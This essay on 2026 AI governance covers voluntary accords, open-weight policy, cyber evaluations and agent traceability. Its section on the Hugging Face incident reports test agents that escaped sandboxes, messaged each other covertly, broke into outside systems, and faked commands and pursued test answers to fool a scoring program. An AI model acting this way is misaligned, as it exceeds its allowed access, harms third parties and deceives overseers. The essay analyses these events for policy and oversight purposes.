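On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. Each company committed itself to four things:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
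- an internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

The Accord is voluntary and creates no penalties. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that Trump called the approach "self-policing". When a reporter asked whether the Accord was binding, he said, "I think it's morally binding, yeah."

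The first version had no deadlines, but administration officials set some when they met the companies on December 3, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The board commitment is weaker, since the companies only "will aim to" have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

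These deadlines make the Accord more useful than most promises of its kind, because anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to find out whether the auditor is any good. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. Each company will choose its own auditor and presumably pay it. Madison wrote that if judges depended on the legislature for their pay, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal", and an auditor who wants to keep a client is in much the same position.

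The board committee has a similar weakness. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, controls a majority of its shareholder votes and can replace directors he is unhappy with. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI already had such a committee at the time of the Hugging Face incident, and that it either wasn't properly informed or failed to act. The Accord also doesn't require the companies to publish what their auditors find, whereas Pennsylvania's Council of Censors reported in public.

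Mowshowitz, who is generally sceptical of the administration, still considers the Accord real progress. He gives most weight to the companies' agreement to meet regularly to set standards. He reads it as close to permission to cooperate on safety without fear of an antitrust case, although it gives them no formal protection. Getting all six companies to sign was an achievement, because Meta, xAI and Nvidia had opposed a standards group that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to lead. But the labs are also supposed to check one another, and companies that meet to agree on safety standards could settle on weak ones, or on ones that a smaller rival can't afford.

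The companies do have a reason to keep their word, because the president can hurt them. The government buys their products, decides whether to sue them, and showed in its dispute with Anthropic how far it would go against a supplier that refused its terms. This may make the Accord more effective in the short run, but it also makes enforcement depend on one man's goodwill. He could forgive a friendly company that ignored the Accord and punish an unfriendly one that followed it, which is the kind of unchecked discretion Madison was trying to prevent.

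The voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 had mixed results. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept the commitments, and the average was only a little over half of the available points. Wang and colleagues could judge only what the companies had disclosed, so some of the low scores may reflect secrecy rather than broken promises. Outsiders would have the same problem judging whether companies keep to the Accord.

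Advocacy groups have already complained about secrecy in the government's own review of AI models. In June Trump ordered a voluntary process for examining the most capable models before their release. The framework for that process was confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the groups sent him on September 9, urged him to publish it.

Congress could strengthen the Accord by writing its steps into law, which its signatories accept may make sense over time. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, has said that transparency and external auditing would be appropriate. Accounting provides a precedent. Before 2002, American companies chose and paid their auditors with little outside supervision, and Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, one of its largest clients, until shortly before Enron collapsed. Congress then created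 a public board to inspect auditors, barred them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and made executives criminally liable for knowingly certifying false accounts. Companies still pay their auditors, but auditors now face greater consequences for ignoring problems in the accounts.

A similar law for AI could have an outside body assign the auditors, require companies to publish a summary of the findings, and protect employees who report that a control doesn't work. It could also let state attorneys general sue when a company ignores its auditor, so that enforcement wouldn't depend entirely on the president. State attorneys general often want to be governor, and suing a famous AI company could help their careers.

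## Open-weight models and the balance between access and misuse

Auditors, courts and state attorneys general can restrain the companies that control AI. Open-weight models offer a different check by letting people do without those companies. Ball wants everyone to have broad access to and control over AI tools, but he also wants no one person to be able to harm thousands easily. Open-weight models may make it hard to achieve both. Most tools don't create this conflict, but an AI model that can find a flaw in a hospital's network for its staff can also find it for a criminal.

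Giving people access to a model is easier to reconcile with safety than giving them control of it. A company can sell access to a closed model to almost anyone and still refuse dangerous requests, but a user with full control of a model can remove its refusals. One general-purpose model can therefore meet both of Ball's conditions only if it would do little harm without its refusals, or if the potential victims of its misuse can defend themselves.

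### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The Commerce Department used its power over exports on national security grounds, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, presumably because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality.

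The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had told it only orally about a possible jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. It amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company also admitted that probably no developer can yet make a model immune to every jailbreak. If Anthropic's account is right, the same standard would have stopped nearly all of the industry's new models.

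Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Both sides of the argument over open weights can cite this case. Anthropic controlled every copy of the model, so the government, which feared the model, could stop its use within hours. For the same reason, hundreds of millions of people who were not suspected of any wrongdoing lost access after a single letter. If Anthropic had published the weights, no order could have recalled the copies, whether or not the danger was real.

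### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 about two weeks after the government lifted the order. The model alarmed Silicon Valley because it came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

Kimi K3 was further behind at hacking. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had it attack a small, poorly defended simulated network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

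The Americans' lead may not last long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two earlier Chinese models hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to repair their systems before anyone can download equally capable models without safeguards.

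### The Open Weights letter

On July 24, three days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, 25 companies signed a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Four days earlier, news reports had said that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Microsoft coordinated the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The first signatories included Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

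The signatories argue in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They ask policymakers to:

- give startups and researchers more access to computing power
- invest in shared datasets and in tools for testing models
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models
- deal with unlawful copying through targeted rules, without restricting distillation (training one model on another's outputs) in general

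They concede that nobody can take back weights once they are published, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

OpenAI changed its public position within days. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on July 22 that both labs were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. By July 27, OpenAI and Google had signed the letter after first staying out. A company can consistently warn about a risk and oppose a ban, but the speed of the change suggests that OpenAI was also thinking about its reputation. Signing required little of OpenAI, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing weights. The list of signatories later grew to more than 270 companies and organisations, including Amazon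 and SpaceX.

Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei wrote in a July 27 post for Anthropic that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He thought that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but do little to stop criminals, since few of them operate as legitimate businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips going to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

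Critics suspected a commercial motive. According to The Next Web, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who founded a Chinese company that makes open models, wrote that who had not signed was "far more interesting than who did". Anthropic profits from keeping its models closed, but so do OpenAI and Google, which both signed. Amodei denied acting out of self-interest, but that doesn't settle the matter, because his proposals on chips and distillation would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His motive doesn't affect his argument about criminals, which is sound.

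### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, employees of the frontier labs published a different letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier, but they didn't ask for a slowdown now.

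The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who by then worked at the AI company Thinking Machines. The total later passed 1,300. That was a lot of people for a public petition about their own employers, but the signatories were only about a tenth of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's.

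Ball also signed the letter. In a statement in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he wrote that he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be "negligent" not to have a plan for one. This fits his principle that some risks need narrow collective action. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, thought the letter far too mild. He objected to its opening, which calls a good future "not guaranteed" when many experts see a real chance that AI will destroy civilisation.

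OpenAI endorsed this letter as a company, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI therefore supports both letters. They are compatible in principle, because one is about who may use finished models and the other is about how fast companies build new ones. But open weights would make a slowdown harder to enforce. Once published models were good enough to do AI research, anyone with enough chips could use them to continue that research while the labs waited.

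In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree on a framework for pacing immediately, without waiting for the federal government, in a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026). The White House Accord later that month included no way to slow development.

### Open models as a check on power

A ruler who no longer needed the people's labour would have an even greater advantage if only he and a few companies had capable AI. Open weights would give opposition parties, unions, newspapers and small countries models that nobody could switch off. These users could also check what a model does, keep their data private and continue using a version that its developer had withdrawn. Open weights protect users better than a contract with a lab does, as Anthropic's customers learned in June.

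In June 2026 Ball also argued that spreading AI widely makes it less likely that a government will nationalise the industry. This is plausible, because a government gains less and angers more people by seizing one lab when many other organisations can run similar models. But spreading AI could also make nationalisation more likely. If someone used a published model to kill thousands of people, many voters would probably want the government to take control of the next one. Wide use didn't prevent the export order on Fable 5, although it may have helped to end the order quickly. If The Harvard Salient reported his October lecture correctly, Ball has since become more willing to consider nationalisation.

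Governments can use open models too, and most have more chips, data and specialists than any union. A state with a thousand times a union's computing power could run roughly a thousand times as many copies of a model. The same open model that helps a newspaper search leaked documents can help the police search everyone's messages, and no developer could revoke their access for doing so.

In Drago and Laine's comparison of bronze and iron weapons, Kimi K3 is for now closer to bronze, because few people own the hardware to run it. Smaller models that run on a laptop are closer to iron, but they are weaker.

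Openness also has supporters who are not liberals. Fortune (2026) noted that China's leader, Xi Jinping, was making much the same case against restrictions as the American companies. A country that is slightly behind has an obvious interest in its rivals' models being open, regardless of its views on its own citizens' freedom.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for restraint in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

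Bostrom's main example is an "easy nuke". Real nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but he asks what would have happened if people could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Deterrence would not have worked, because a few people would have used such a weapon even if it meant their own deaths.

The argument depends more on numbers than on human nature. Suppose a billion people could use a model and one in ten million of them wanted to kill as many people as possible. That would be 100 people. A safeguard that stopped 99% of them would still let one through, and with an easy nuke that person could destroy a city. These figures are invented, but they show why open release of a dangerous enough model would be unsafe even if almost everyone had good intentions.

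Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball. He also sets a much higher threshold for devastation than Ball does, requiring the death of 15% of the world's population or an economic collapse of similar severity. A model could therefore fail Ball's test, which is about harm to thousands, without coming close to being a black ball in Bostrom's sense.

The argument is most convincing in biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. In software, by contrast, a company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day. The Open Weights signatories reason mostly from software, so their claim that wide access helps defenders may be right about software but wrong about viruses.

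Bostrom's remedies are a serious problem for Ball. To survive a black ball that anyone could use, a society would need to prevent almost every attempt to use it, which could require watching everyone all the time. Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance could support a tyranny. A government that adopted it to prevent mass murder would gain the independence from its people that Ball fears. This gives Ball a reason to keep the most dangerous capabilities from spreading, because a society that let them spread might accept total surveillance as the lesser evil.

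### The British cyber tests

There is little direct evidence of what one malicious person could do with an open model. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found in September that most documented criminal use of AI had involved closed models. This shows that criminals can use closed models, but it is weaker evidence about which kind is safer, because the companies that run closed models watch for misuse and report it. OpenAI found and disrupted a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT, but probably nobody would have noticed if the gang had run an open model on its own computers.

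On December 1, AISI published its most worrying result so far. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated company network without human help in all 23 completed runs. The network had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would take over such a network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical run with the newer model took about 15 hours and cost $168, which many attackers could afford.

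The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one of the usual Windows protections was off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, though without a password. The test didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

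Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

The test was run without safeguards, which makes it less realistic for a closed model but more realistic for an open one, whose users can remove them. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI expects open-weight models could have comparable abilities in 2027. A break-in at one company usually doesn't harm thousands of people, but one at a hospital or a power company could. On this evidence, a model like GPT-6.2 Astra can't yet meet both of Ball's conditions. Its users have access but little control while safeguards are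 in place, and releasing its weights would give control both to them and to anyone who wanted to attack a hospital.

### Who gains power under the compromises

Between keeping a model closed and publishing it at once, developers and governments have several options. Each shifts power to someone different.

| Option | Who gains power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered access: only vetted users get the full model | Whoever does the vetting | Outsiders and small organisations may not pass |
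| Defenders first: security teams get the model before the public | Established organisations, for a few months | It helps only where defenders can act quickly |
| Delayed release: the developer publishes the weights later | Labs keep their lead, but users gain permanent control of older models | Rival developers may not wait |

Labs already combine tiered access with a head start for defenders. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets vetted organisations use its cyber models early to find and fix flaws, without giving them the weights. This is sensible for software that many people depend on. But a bank will pass a lab's vetting more easily than a lone researcher or a dissident group, and a government could press the lab to reject the government's critics. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says restricted access may also favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

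Delayed release comes closest to what Ball wants. Ordinary people would always be somewhat behind the labs, but they would own models that neither a lab nor a government could take back. The delay should depend on how long defenders need to respond, which may be months for software. For some biological capabilities, no delay might be long enough.

Developers could instead leave the dangerous knowledge out of a model before publishing it. In October, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective and selective safeguard, though further training might undo it. If the safeguard can be made to withstand further training, one model could satisfy both of Ball's conditions in biology, because users could control everything about it and still not get help with a weapon. Doing the same for hacking would be harder, because repairing a program takes largely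 the same knowledge as attacking it.

All of these options require somebody to judge when a model is dangerous. Amodei wants to base that judgment on mandatory tests, which is better than leaving it to the labs or banning Chinese models. But whoever sets the pass mark gains a veto over every developer. In June the government used such a veto without publishing a standard. A law with published thresholds and quick court appeals would leave officials less room to punish a company they disliked.

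### Ownership

Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* criticises both letters from the left, arguing that they point towards a two-tier system in which everyone uses AI but a few corporations still own the most powerful models and the infrastructure. Neither letter addresses who should own AI, or whether the public may refuse it. Truthout also notes that open weights usually come without the full training code and data, so users can run a model without knowing how its developer made it.

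The criticism is fair to the Open Weights letter, which promises customers control but would let them own only copies of a model. It is less fair to Pacing the Frontier, whose signatories made one narrow request and would probably not have agreed on who should own the companies they work for. Truthout wants workers and communities to govern AI but doesn't explain how they could do so without relying on the state. If the state took over the labs, it would gain the source of income and force that Ball fears most.

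Still, most people who want to run a large open model must rent computers from a cloud company, which limits the control Ball hopes they will have over their own tools. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that business, Nvidia supplies most of the advanced chips, and all four signed the letter. A government that wanted to keep Americans from using Kimi K3 could order a few cloud companies to stop running the model, even though it could not recall the weights.

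## The Hugging Face incident and tracing AI actions to someone responsible

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to break in, whereas most of the dispute over open models concerns people who would use them to do harm. Ball cites the incident in his essay. It is a hard test for bounded legibility, his proposal for tracing high-stakes AI actions to someone responsible, because for days neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents they were.

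### What happened

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 exercises. In each one, an agent must attack a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI ran the exercises in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another. It left out many of the safeguards it uses on its public models to measure everything the tested models could do.

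OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never intended to release. The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. Some found ways to leave messages for other agents and to reach the internet. Of the exercises they discussed, 93% were among those 198.

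An outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The main events were:

- **May:** Agents in training begin leaving messages and reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices some of this late in the month, but its significance doesn't reach the people who handle the trouble in July.
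- **July 4–8:** The agents' activity crashes a shared service on OpenAI's network. OpenAI repairs it, which also wipes the messages, and resumes testing. The agents soon find another way to communicate.
- **July 9–13:** Agents attack Hugging Face.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it.
- **July 19–21:** A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate. It connects its agents to the attack on July 20 and says so publicly the next day.

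OpenAI made the connection almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16 to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI. On July 20, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that OpenAI's agents had used. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the attack.

The agents obtained some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no sign of tampering with the public models or datasets and had informed the police. The agents also used four accounts on four other services, according to a July 28 update from OpenAI (2026).

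Later discoveries made the July attack look less isolated. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May 13. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI had disclosed part of this activity but apparently not all. Also in May, thousands of OpenAI agents posted about 18,000 messages on a German wiki they only had permission to read, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*.

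Anthropic found a similar problem when it reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs. In three cases, Claude had entered other organisations' systems after a configuration mistake left those tests connected to the internet.

### The response in Brussels and at OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before they told the public, officials said in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission gained new powers over developers of general-purpose models on August 2 and asked both companies for more information in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the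 companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, though not tests under real-world conditions, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore doubt it applies. But a Commission official took the view that the Act can apply once a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the European market. A court may not adopt the official's reading, but it makes more sense as policy, because an exemption for research is hard to justify once the research has damaged someone else's property.

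OpenAI paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

### What the incident shows about loss of control

Ball published his essay six days before OpenAI and the outside investigators released their reports. The reports support both parts of his modest conclusion, that agents can exceed their tasks and build on one another's discoveries in ways their operators neither expected nor authorised.

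The incident gives more mixed support to his further point that decentralisation doesn't solve every problem. If a thousand companies ran agents like these, there would be more badly built sandboxes and more escapes. But the attack came from a closed lab's research model, and Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model to investigate it. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own computers.

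Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, was far more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), written in a personal capacity, she judged that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within another six months. Those agents could bring newer models into the operation and weaken the company's security, while the company might hand over more and more of its work to them.

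Cotra's best evidence is how the agents worked together. Some risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the group. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained a faked command, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face already had a way to get the answers to the test, though OpenAI first reported that the agents were looking for those answers. They were trying to learn how to fool the program they expected to check their work. OpenAI later found that its version of the program didn't make the check they were trying to get around.

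The same facts also limit what the incident can show. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the faked records were meant for the scoring program, not for people. Some agents refused to take part, calling the attack unethical in their written reasoning. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during these exercises when run with the instructions and software that accompany its public products. People at both companies could stop the agents once they knew about them.

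Cotra replies that agents able to fool a scoring program could just as easily try to fool human investigators. This is a good reason for concern about the next incident, but "more than halfway" to a takeover is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure that distance. The investigators studied only July 7 to 13, so they can't say whether agents altered records later. The incident is strong evidence that a leading lab can lose track of its agents for weeks, but much weaker evidence that the lab couldn't regain control after finding out.

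There have been similar incidents. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In his October lecture, Ball said he expected such incidents to get worse, so much of the governance of frontier AI would take shape in a state of crisis, The Harvard Crimson reported.

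### Which actions count as high-stakes

Ball's principle of bounded legibility covers AI actions that affect "the physical wellbeing or property of bystanders". It would apply to an agent that flies a delivery drone, moves money out of someone's account or changes the settings on a hospital pump, but not to one that helps someone write a political pamphlet.

This leaves out some of what Ball fears most. If a government AI agent compiles a list of everyone who attended a protest, it hasn't yet harmed anyone's body or property, so under Ball's wording nobody would have to answer for the list until the police used it. A separate rule for governments would cover such cases. It could require every consequential action by a state's AI to be traceable to a named official, whether or not it caused physical harm, because a government has no claim to the anonymity that protects a private speaker.

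It is also hard to know in advance which actions will be high-stakes. One of the earliest messages in OpenAI's timeline was a harmless note asking other agents for a missing file. If records begin only after something has gone wrong, they will omit the most useful evidence of how it happened.

A workable rule would probably depend on the type of command. A bank could require an agent to present a credential, a digital proof about who is behind it, before moving money but not before looking up an interest rate. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of options for a service, from recording nothing to requiring proof once per session, for each command or for each message. More frequent proof makes an action easier to trace but also lets the service follow everything the agent does there.

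### What must be traceable, and to whom

To trace an action, an investigator has to establish which agent performed it and who is responsible for that agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tool for each step. An agent ID identifies one running copy of an AI system and can connect it to any agents it starts. Identity binding checks who a person or company is and links them to the agent. The link doesn't have to be public, just as only some people can look up a car's owner from its licence plate.

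An investigator also needs to know what the responsible person allowed. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) builds on the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. The agent carries one token that identifies the user, another that identifies the agent, and a third that records what the user has authorised it to do. If an agent with permission to spend $200 on train tickets spends $5,000 on shares, the third token is evidence that it exceeded its instructions.

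Personhood credentials have nearly the opposite purpose. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. A government or another trusted institution gives each person only one credential. The holder can use it under a different pseudonym on each website, and neither the websites nor the issuer can connect the pseudonyms.

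| Tool | What it establishes | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | Which agent acted | Who is responsible, unless someone has linked it to a person |
| Delegation token | Who authorised the agent, and to do what | Whether the user's instructions caused the harm |
| Personhood credential | That a real person is behind an account | Who that person is |

Bounded legibility requires agent IDs and delegation for high-stakes actions, with the user's name hidden until there is a good reason to reveal it. For most other uses, a personhood credential or no credential would be enough. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), an earlier paper led by Chan, similarly suggests that including a user's identity may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings such as critical infrastructure.

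Technical standards are still immature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes a principle of "traceable identity", under which investigators could establish which agent did what, for whom and with what permission. It calls for credentials that expire and that an agent can't pass on. But *AI Identity*, an April 2026 survey of the field, found no technical standard that covers the whole chain of delegation from a person through one agent to another.

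### A worked example

The most developed design for hidden but traceable identity comes from China, where state bodies have built a national system and planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026. In a paper published before the launch, He and colleagues describe the system but report no results from its use. Several of them work for organisations involved in running it. The example below adapts the design to a country where only a court can order a trace.

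Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to control the boilers in his building through a heating company's online service, and tells it to cut costs. A mistake in the company's system also lets the agent control the boilers in the building next door, and it turns off the heating there in January. The pipes freeze and burst, flooding a neighbour's flat.

1. Before any of this, the landlord proved his identity to an identity office. The office sent a separate agent registry a reference number and confirmed that it belonged to a real person. It didn't send his name.
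2. The registry linked the number to the landlord's agent and issued the agent a credential. The identity office knows the landlord but not his agent, and the registry knows the agent but not the landlord.
3. The heating company lets anyone ask about prices but requires a credential for commands that change a boiler's settings. The agent signs its command, and the company checks the signature and keeps a record. The company learns that a verified person is behind the agent, but not who.
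4. The neighbour sues an unnamed defendant and shows the court the damage and the company's record.
5. The judge finds the evidence good enough and orders the registry to hand over the reference number for that agent. A second order requires the identity office to match the number to a name.
6. The neighbour can now sue the landlord by name. The landlord can argue that the heating company or the agent's developer was at fault.

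The neighbour now has someone to sue, but no compensation yet. *AI Identity* found that no jurisdiction had established rules on liability for autonomous agents. Ball wants to trace actions to a "responsible" human or organisation. A credential can only identify a human or organisation, and legislators and courts have to decide who is responsible.

### Would it have helped in July?

Credentials of this kind probably wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't mean for its agents to reach the internet, so it would have had no reason to give them credentials for use there. The agents used login details belonging to Hugging Face users, which they had found exposed online. A trace would have led first to those users, who had done nothing wrong.

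One of the Singapore proposals, that cloud platforms tie each credential to the computers its owner normally uses, might have made the attack harder. A stolen credential would not work on other computers. But the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws, and an agent that takes over a computer may be able to use any credentials that work there.

Monitoring would have helped the victim more than learning afterwards who was responsible, because an alert can let somebody stop an attack. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate knowing what to look for, so it may be optimistic. The company already had such a system in July but wasn't running it on these tests.

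Tracing could have prevented harm indirectly by exposing an earlier, smaller incident. Outsiders didn't connect the May 13 probing to OpenAI's agents until September. If Hugging Face had been able to trace it at the time, it could have warned OpenAI almost two months before the July attack. This is the best argument for applying bounded legibility to attempts as well as to completed harm, though tracing would still require the agents to carry something traceable.

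Even a quick trace would not have explained why some agents attacked and others refused. In the Chinese system, agents started by another agent can share its credential, so a trace might lead only to the whole group, which would be enough to identify OpenAI but not to tell the agents apart. *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) reports that after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, still had to ask for the full records so that independent researchers could study them. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, but bounded legibility as Ball describes it requires neither kind of access.

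The prospect of blame can also prevent harm by making a company more careful, but only if the company expects to be penalized. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* argues that a person who did what the agents did would probably have broken US computer crime law. The law is less clear when no person directed the attack. The firm asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause such harm should be an offence. Such a law would give a lab a stronger reason to monitor its tests than a credential would.

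### Agents without credentials

Criminals won't register their agents. They can run an open model on their own computers, steal someone else's credential, or pay a poor person to register an agent for them. Chan and colleagues point out that people can steal agent IDs, which are useful only if other parties recognise them.

The usual answer is to make the services that agents use responsible for checking credentials. A bank can refuse to move money for any agent without a credential, just as it refuses to open an account for someone without identification. This would stop many ordinary crimes, because a thief has to deal with a bank or a shop at some point. It does little against an attacker who breaks into a system and bypasses the check.

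An agent can also pretend to be a person, which is a bigger difficulty. If a service requires credentials only from agents, dishonest users will have their agents log in as humans. The service may then require identification from everyone, including people who have never used an agent. Personhood credentials could reduce the need for this by letting visitors prove that a real person holds the account while staying anonymous. But that person could still hand the account to an agent afterwards.

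The Chinese system is voluntary, but He and colleagues acknowledge that the pressure to join will grow as more services require it. People who need a credential for banking, travel and work can't realistically decline it. A law based on Ball's principle should therefore also specify where services may not demand identification.

### Who holds the keys

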